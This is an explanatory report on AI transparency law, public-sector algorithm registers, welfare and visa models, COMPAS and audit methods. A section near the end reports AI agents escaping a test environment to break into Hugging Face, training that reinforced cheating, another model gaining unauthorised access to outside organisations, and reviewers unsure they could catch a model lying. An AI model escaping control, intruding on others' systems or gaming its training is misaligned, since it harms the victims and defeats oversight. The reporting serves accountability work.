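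California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to embed hidden information in images, video and audio where this is technically feasible, including the company's name, the system's name and version, and the date. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, only weeks after the Act came into force, kept this requirement but applied it to more systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act used to cover only generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers those of any size that are publicly accessible in California.

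SB 1000 also dropped the requirement that companies offer users the option of adding a visible label. People who want to know where a video came from have to upload the file, or enter its address, in a free "disclosure verification tool". Each company's tool only has to identify content from that company's own systems. If it finds nothing, another company's AI may still have made the video, so the user may have to try several tools. The requirements do not cover text, so an AI-written refusal letter from Alice's bank would need no mark.

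The law also covers companies that license a system from another company and then change it so that it no longer complies. Once the original company knows of this, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the original company must tell the attorney general. But companies have no duty to look for violations, so one that never checks what its customers do may have nothing to report.

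Hidden marks are useful to platforms and researchers who can scan many files automatically, but much less useful to someone who sees a convincing video and has no reason to doubt it. A federal bill described in Maui Now's *Schatz introduces AI-generated content transparency bill* (2026) would instead require clear labels when people view AI-made material or talk to a chatbot. Visible labels are easier for the public to use, although people can misunderstand them.

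### The federal government's voluntary framework

The United States has no general federal law that requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that events soon made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

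In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests the government runs, what results would lead it to object, or whether it treats competing companies alike. A developer might disclose a great deal to the government without making its models any more transparent to the people who use them.

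Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill on 24 September that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Earlier that month, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. That proposal goes further than the bill in one respect, because a company could disclose everything about a dangerous model and still fail to show that it had acted reasonably.

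*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a narrower proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The proposal would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the federal government a closer look at work that mostly happens before any product exists.

### Should companies disclose to regulators in private?

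A regulator may need a full account of how a model got past its safeguards to judge whether the company has fixed the problem, but publishing that account could help someone repeat the attack. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because a lawyer who expects a report to appear in the newspapers or in a lawsuit will probably advise the company to write as little as possible. Fines for failing to report only partly solve this problem, because the company still decides how much to write and often whether a borderline event counts. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

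The main objection is that nobody outside can check what the regulator does with the information. The regulator might overlook a serious warning, accept a weak excuse or favour one company over another. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a related complaint in a September letter to Senate leaders, arguing that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into whether AI companies followed best practices or kept their own safety commitments. The groups welcomed the companies' recent voluntary disclosures but wanted binding standards and compulsory independent audits.

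The letter comes from campaigners for stricter regulation. Its claim that the public has no meaningful insight is too strong, because system cards and SB 53 frameworks provide some. Its point about verification is more convincing, because only the company, and perhaps a regulator, can see most of the evidence about whether the company keeps its promises.

Regulators can publish their conclusions while keeping sensitive details private. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on whether companies broke the rules, including the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty, while protecting confidential information. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incident reports without identifying the companies. The European approach is more useful to a customer choosing between products, though only after the Office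 has decided. California's summary could reveal a growing problem sooner, but a bank could not learn from it whether its own supplier had the incident.

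## How open are public bodies about the algorithms they use?

Someone refused a loan without a good explanation can try another bank, but someone who needs welfare benefits in Amsterdam or a visa for Canada has nowhere else to apply. Public bodies also have powers that banks lack. Dutch welfare officials can demand an applicant's bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and sometimes visit their home unannounced.

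Many government systems choose which files officials spend their limited time examining closely, but don't decide the cases. *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a risk model that a municipality uses only to choose which recipients to invite for an interview. An employee then judges whether the person is entitled to the benefit.

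The GDPR's right to an explanation may not help the people such a model selects, because the municipality can argue that an invitation is not a decision with significant effects. But an investigation can delay money that someone needs. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications find no evidence of wrongdoing.

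### What the registers contain

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that a government body uses. Britain's consists of records that public bodies write to a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard was voluntary until 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (May 2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a total of 125 in 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives an undated count of 136 records from 73 public bodies.

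The duty clearly made a difference, though not by itself. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official who had to get departments to comply, told the Open Government Partnership that teams that agreed in a meeting would not necessarily submit their records immediately. Her team had to draw up a plan for working with them.

It is hard to tell how complete the British register is, because nobody has published a count of all the tools that belong in it. The government kept its promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for the tools it had identified in its departments by March of that year, but the promise did not cover the public bodies associated with those departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions where openness could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. Some of these exemptions are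 reasonable, but they probably cover many of the systems used to detect fraud and crime, where a mistake can do the most damage.

Registers can also miss important software that nobody regards as AI. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications for Canadian officers. Immigration lawyers complained that Chinook led to generic refusals, while the immigration department maintains that it is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Even simple rules can discriminate. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hand-written rule that denies a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. Anybody could read this rule without noticing that it might exclude women on maternity leave.

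The Dutch Algorithm Register labels the systems that matter most, but the entries for some of them are incomplete. Its *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists a tool that compares faces when people register with the city. The tool is in use and labelled "impactful", but the field for its impact assessment is blank. The same field is blank for a high-risk system elsewhere in the register, with a note in the description that more specific information will follow. Australian federal agencies must publish AI transparency statements, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many agencies failed to make them easy to find or informative.

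There is little evidence about who reads what public bodies publish about their algorithms. *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, from openresearch.amsterdam, reports a May 2023 survey of 99 residents, 94% of whom had never heard of the city's algorithm register. After reading a short explanation, 39% said they would use it and 45% were unsure. One resident pointed out that it would be useful only to someone who already knew that an algorithm had contributed to a decision. The survey is small and old, but this objection applies to every register that describes systems rather than individual cases. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise found, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), that people often don't know when AI affects them.

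According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, British officials analysed published records in March 2026 to judge how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Judging this also requires asking the people who read them.

In the Amsterdam survey, 90% wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm. Another respondent suggested publishing how many objections to such decisions had succeeded. Residents might learn more from that figure than from a description of the software. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. But the main purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes, and it can do that even for people who distrust the system.

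### A register entry for a welfare model

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry covers Smart Check, a model Amsterdam tried out in 2023 to select welfare applications for investigation. The entry is much fuller than those with blank fields.

| Subject | What a resident can learn | What she can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The model is out of use, and its end date was September 2023 | Why the city stopped |
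| Purpose | It labelled applications as worth investigating or not | How many it labelled, and how often it was wrong |
| Data | Citizen number, address, housing, earlier benefits, assets, income | The 15 exact inputs, and which ones raise the score |
| Staff | One employee checks the label, another investigates and a third decides | How often staff overrule the model |
| Bias | The model treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics | The figures behind this claim, or what the pilot found |
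| Impact assessments | The names of three, with a link to one | What the other two concluded |
| Contact | An email address | How to find out whether the model flagged her, or how to object |

The entry is also out of date in a way that favours the city. The city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, but it still describes the pilot as under way and says the city will decide afterwards whether the method is better for residents. It also still says that the model picks out applications better than staff do. For English readers, automatic translation has turned welfare applications into "life support" applications.

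### What Amsterdam opened to scrutiny

The city was far more open with journalists than its register entry suggests. In January 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the model's code, documents and data, and the city immediately agreed. Lighthouse Reports explains its analysis of this material in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It did the analysis alongside an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

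Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted to avoid another disaster like the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It therefore chose a readable additive model, which gives each input its own curve, and left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The journalists could make up an applicant and see the model's score.

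The curves don't show whether the model treats groups fairly, because a seemingly neutral input may be more common in one group than in another. Checking for fairness requires results for real applicants, but data protection law prevented the city from handing over their records. The city instead ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned the totals for each group. Lighthouse had to trust these totals. It saw no sign that anyone had altered them, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

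The original model gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged anyway | 25.86% | 43.88% |

By three of these measures the model was harder on people without Dutch citizenship, but by the second it was harder on Dutch citizens. A city could publish any one of these rows truthfully and give the wrong impression. Amsterdam chose to equalise the third, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That row is the product of the two above it:

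(share flagged) × (share of flags that are wrong) = (share wrongly flagged)

For Dutch citizens this is 34.58% × 39.60% ≈ 13.70%. If flags are wrong more often in one group than in another, the city can make the products equal only by flagging the groups at different rates. In that case, no correction can make the model fair by all these measures.

The city adjusted the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the opposite among cases that had not needed investigation. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones, and afterwards the difference nearly disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not looked for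 this gap, which was found because Lighthouse asked for results on parenthood.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

During the pilot, nearly 1,600 real applications went through the model. By Lighthouse's account, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than staff at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

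The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher cut-off could have fixed that, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of the model's performance is easier to check because Lighthouse published the totals. The two accounts of bias may differ less than they seem to. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them and 12.3% of the men. In a pilot of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

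The official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, had reached the same conclusion earlier. It heard a detailed presentation in late 2021 and asked the city in March 2022 to abandon the project, arguing that analysing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs in response, but went ahead. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

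The journalists published the outside analysis a year and a half later, too late to stop the model. It still gives other cities a detailed account of what can go wrong, which the register entry does not.

Amsterdam then went back to having staff choose whom to investigate, although its own tests had found that staff wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025, so residents know less about bias in the staff's decisions than about bias in the abandoned model.

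### Canada's visa triage

Canada requires departments to assess the impact of an automated system before using it. Das and colleagues compared what applicants for temporary visas wrote on Reddit with the published assessment of a system that sorts their applications into tiers by complexity. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility in some tiers, but it can't refuse anyone, and an officer always makes the final decision.

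The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Only nine of the risk questions ask for a longer written answer. The answers produce a score, which placed this system at level two of four, the level for moderate and reversible effects. The department also published a review by the National Research Council, which praised the system's decision tree model for its transparency. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

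But it did not explain the tree to applicants. The published documents give little detail about which facts the system uses, how it defines the tiers, or how a tier affects the wait. The officers don't see the rules either. This should keep them from deferring to the software, but it also means an officer can't tell an applicant why her file went into a slower tier.

Applicants tried to work out the criteria among themselves. Of 3,227 posts in five forums, the researchers studied the roughly 5% that concerned these visas. In one, a user asked why a friend's refusal letter cited insufficient finances when he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. Others advised applicants to prove they owned property or get a letter from their employer approving their leave. When the official waiting time rose from about 210 days to more than 390, people compared their own waits to make better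 forecasts.

The department and the applicants largely had different concerns. The assessment mentions tests for gender bias, while applicants wanted to know whether their nationality, savings or an American visa would count. The department rated the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the system never refuses anyone. But a long wait can make someone miss a wedding or lose a job offer, and the people with the simplest applications gain most from faster processing.

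The study does not show that the triage system caused any particular delay or refusal. The posts aren't representative, and their writers rarely mentioned algorithms. Officers make every refusal, so vague letters would be just as much of a problem if the department used no software. Publishing the exact rules could also help people game them. The department could still publish the typical wait in each tier, which would reveal little about the rules and answer one of the applicants' main questions.

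### Would the reasons stand up on appeal?

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) proposes judging an official explanation by whether it justifies the decision under the governing law. An explanation can be faithful to a model and easy to read but still give a reason the law doesn't allow. The test also works for decisions made without AI.

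They tried it on CalFresh, California's food benefit programme. A language model translated the programme's rules into logic, for example:

gross income > limit for the household's size → not eligible

It then translated the reasons in the agency's letter in the same way. A program called a solver checked whether the rules, the facts, the reasons and the outcome could all be true together. If they couldn't, the solver listed the rules in conflict.

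In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man who lived alone. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the income test used a limit of $2,082. The county's explanation passed the solver's check. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the same explanation, it failed, and the solver identified the income rule as the reason.

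The researchers did this with 50 cases from appeal hearings. The solver gave the right verdict in 90% of the cases about student status and in all the cases in the other four categories. It was worse at identifying the relevant rules, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers created every failing case by reversing the outcome. An agency is unlikely to write that someone's income is too high and then approve the benefit. Real mistakes are subtler, such as using last year's limit or overlooking an exception. A better test would use letters that judges had found inadequate.

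The San Diego case also shows that a legally valid explanation may not be very useful. At his hearing, the man did not dispute the amounts. He said someone had told him that his unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income. According to the hearing record, the county wrote to him that his income was above the maximum for one person. That explanation met the legal test but didn't mention that the county had counted those benefits, which he needed to know before deciding whether to appeal.

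The proposal sets a sensible minimum for programmes with precise rules, but, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge, it is less suited to decisions that leave room for judgement. The Canadian refusal letter might well pass the test because it cited the right regulation and gave a recognised ground, even though it did not show how much money would have been enough. The test also applies only once there is a decision. In Amsterdam, an investigator could ask for an applicant's bank statements before anyone had decided her case, and the final letter could meet every legal requirement without mentioning that a model had picked her out.

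## When does transparency lead to accountability?

An applicant in Amsterdam could hardly hold anyone to account for a model she had never heard of. Even if the city had told her about it, she would have needed what Bovens calls a forum, a body that could question officials, judge their conduct and bring about consequences. Disclosure can fail to produce accountability at any of these steps. In a Wisconsin sentencing appeal, the court could ask questions but got few answers. Under a New York City hiring law, most of the information was never published. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, consequences followed only after years.

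### A sentence and a secret formula

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report that officials prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

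Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal record that went into them. But Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not find out how the program combined these facts. On appeal, he argued that a judge must rely on accurate information, and that nobody could tell whether a score was accurate without knowing how it was calculated.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It thought that checking the inputs was enough, and noted that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and had said he would have imposed it without COMPAS. At the hearing, the court repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. The court refused Northpointe's request to submit its own brief. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding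 of COMPAS was a significant problem.

The ruling requires sentencing reports in Wisconsin that include COMPAS scores to warn the judge that the formula is secret, that no study had validated the program on the state's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The warning is a weak remedy, since a judge who learns that the formula is secret still can't tell whether a particular score is too high.

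Journalists at ProPublica had meanwhile found out more about COMPAS than Loomis could. They used Florida's public records law to get more than 18,000 people's scores from the Broward County sheriff, and compared them with later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the program had rated 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both statements can be true, as with the competing measures of fairness in Amsterdam. ProPublica published two months before the ruling, and the court cited its work when explaining the warning. Loomis could not learn from any of this whether his own score was right.

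### How the Dutch scandal came out

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Lack of Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. Officials demanded back whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who had made small mistakes or none. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) describes bankruptcies, broken families and thousands of children in foster care. Parents who challenged the system were told that officials had no access to the model's inputs, and some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

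| Who asked | How they got information | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and their lawyers | Requests for their own files, some of which arrived almost entirely blacked out | Little, because the highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rules until October 2019 |
| National Ombudsman | Power to investigate complaints | A critical report in 2017, which the government was slow to act on |
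| Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws | Sources and internal documents | Questions in parliament |
| Members of parliament | Right to information from ministers | The responsible junior minister resigned in December 2019 |
| Data protection authority | Power to demand records | A finding of unlawful discrimination in 2020, and a fine of €2.75 million in 2021 |
| Parliamentary committee | Power to question ministers and officials under oath | A damning report in December 2020, after which the government resigned |

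Each group built on what the previous one had done. The parents had the strongest reason to ask questions but the least power to get answers. The committee could compel testimony, but it might never have sat without the parents, the journalists and a few persistent politicians. Busuioc and her co-authors compare journalists to fire alarms, which alert a parliament to a problem that it then has to deal with, and that seems to describe this case fairly.

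Accountability came mostly from blacked-out files, internal documents and testimony, and less than one might expect from information about the model. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her memo became public only in 2020. The model helped determine whom officials examined, but the ruinous demands came from the way people applied the repayment rules. A perfect explanation of a family's risk score would have revealed the discrimination years earlier, but the family would still have owed the money.

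The consequences were also fairly mild, even though the government fell. The cabinet resigned two months before an election that was already due, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed in office afterwards. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, but many waited years for their cases to be settled in full.

### Few audits in New York

New York City tried to make employers disclose before anybody had to fight for the information. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

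(share of the group that the tool selects) ÷ (share of the most-selected group that it selects)

If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using its tool, though a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, for example as giving the software's score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition and doesn't have to tell anyone what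 it decided. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law.

The city could have found out, but it made little effort to. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

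Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work. Candidates are supposed to learn about the software from the employer's notice, so if the employer doesn't post one, they are less likely to know they have anything to complain about. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, so a company with an embarrassing ratio may well decide that it is cheaper to risk a fine than to publish the ratio.

### Three objections to transparency

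Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) is probably the best-known critique of the idea that people can hold an algorithm to account by looking inside it. They list ten limitations of transparency. For example, information has no effect if its audience lacks the power to act on it, an organisation can hide important information in a mass of documents, and a system may have changed by the time anyone understands it. They would rather examine the people, institutions and software together. Even if Northpointe had published its formula, Loomis would still not have known how well it predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, or how much it had influenced the judge.

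Their argument works well against the claim that transparency is a sufficient remedy, but much less well against the claim that it is a necessary one. A validation study from Wisconsin would also have been a disclosure, about the system instead of the code. Busuioc and colleagues add that when nobody acts on published information, the fault lies with the bodies that should have acted, so those bodies should be strengthened. This is a little too convenient, because lawmakers have limited time and a duty to publish can make them think they have dealt with a problem, as may have happened in New York.

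Busuioc and colleagues object to treating explanation as transparency. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original documents or data, from communication, in which an organisation describes what it continues to keep hidden. Explanation is a form of communication, so the organisation chooses what goes into it, and often nobody outside can check it. Once regulators accept explanations as transparency, the company no longer has to disclose anything, and secrecy starts to look normal. They made this argument about a draft of the EU's AI Act, but it also applies to the credit agency's first answer to the Austrian phone customer CK, who could not check that answer against the agency's calculation.

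Most people can't use raw disclosure themselves, but Busuioc and colleagues argue that lawyers, academics, journalists and campaigners can read it for them. The Broward County records support this. Disclosing original records also has problems. They often contain personal data, which is why Amsterdam could not hand over its applicants' files, and an organisation that expects to publish its records may be careful about what it writes down. An explanation replaces disclosure only if nobody can compare it with the records. The ruling in CK's case provided for both explanation and disclosure, since an authority or court can examine what the agency keeps secret from her.

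In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that technical disclosure mainly empowers experts from private companies, who understand the models far better than citizens or even officials do, and who answer to neither. She also criticizes counterfactual explanations. They help people get what they want, but they also give whoever runs the system power over those people, because people have to follow advice they can't examine. Her example is a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must change to keep their child. The parents would have so much at stake that they would have to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

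Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system in terms the public can argue about, such as who gains, who is harmed by its errors and why that is acceptable. Amsterdam's Participation Council argued in these terms when it called the city's welfare model disproportionate, and it did not need the code to do so.

Somebody still has to check the facts behind this kind of justification. Lighthouse Reports could question Amsterdam's claims about fairness only because the city had given it access to the model. Pamuk's proposal therefore seems to need technical disclosure, so that experts who don't work for the companies can check the facts and the public can argue about whether those facts justify the policy. Her objection to counterfactuals is stronger for a state than for a lender, because Alice can ignore the bank's advice about her debts and apply to another lender.

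### The Hugging Face incident as a disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI wrote to it the next day as a worried customer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI therefore could not have disclosed its role before 20 July, because it did not know about it.

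OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. According to Forlini, it was less technical than Hugging Face's July report and left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had carried out the investigation at OpenAI's request.

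A month earlier, METR had described what a full investigation of such an incident would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main requirements, and the reviewers got some of them.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | One of the two, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
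| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The reviewers' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts. Accountability requires this kind of questioning, although OpenAI was free to refuse.

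The agreement limited the review to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would be effective. A regulator would most want independent answers to those questions. OpenAI did publish some of its own findings about training. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the company found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. The admission is embarrassing, so it is probably sincere, but no outsider has checked it.

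OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, apart from a description of its scope and terms. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted. It took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. A body with the power to demand entry would not have had to worry about losing future invitations.

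The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

All of this was voluntary. California's SB 53 did not apply (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), presumably because it defines an incident narrowly. Authorities with power over OpenAI became involved later. The EU AI Office judged the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It asked Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three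 outside organisations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

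Nobody has yet imposed a penalty. On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations were possible that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The voluntary reports probably helped officials know what to ask, but they may also lead other companies to publish less in future, unless the law requires them to report such incidents.

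### What a third-party audit adds

In a third-party audit, an independent body examines a system or company against a standard and reports what it finds. A review that a company invites, limits and can edit is better than none, but it is not what most people mean by an audit. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI wants third-party audits to become normal for frontier developers, and argues that auditors need deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish.

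AVERI's framework defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept a good deal of information without verifying it. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. AVERI recommends the first level as a minimum for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Knowing the level of an audit would help a customer such as Alice's bank, because "audited" alone could mean a few days with selected files or years of inspection.

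Auditors also have to decide what to examine. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside assessors to examine training as well as the finished model. As MINT Research explains, Apollo expects some warning signs to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before anyone tests the final version. Apollo proposes giving assessors intermediate versions of the model, then the training data, and finally the record of how the developer responded when it noticed a problem. That record would have covered much of what OpenAI excluded from the METR review.

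### Testing a model without showing the questions

Even when a company and an auditor are both willing, testing a model can put either the test questions or the model at risk. If the auditor sends its questions to the company's model in the usual way, the company can see them, and they may end up in the training data of a later model, which would then score well without being any safer. If the company gives the auditor its model instead, it risks losing a very expensive secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid both risks, which Google, AVERI and others tried in the summer of 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model.

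They used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software that is running, which lets a user check that nobody has swapped the program. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and any code for analysing the answers.
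2. One of them starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software.
4. If they need to, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
5. Both upload the real material. They may black out parts of their code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
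7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should receive it.

AVERI tested the model with unused questions from AILuminate, a private set of safety tests covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. A trial in 2024 had used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of public data, so this was the first time both sides had real secrets to protect.

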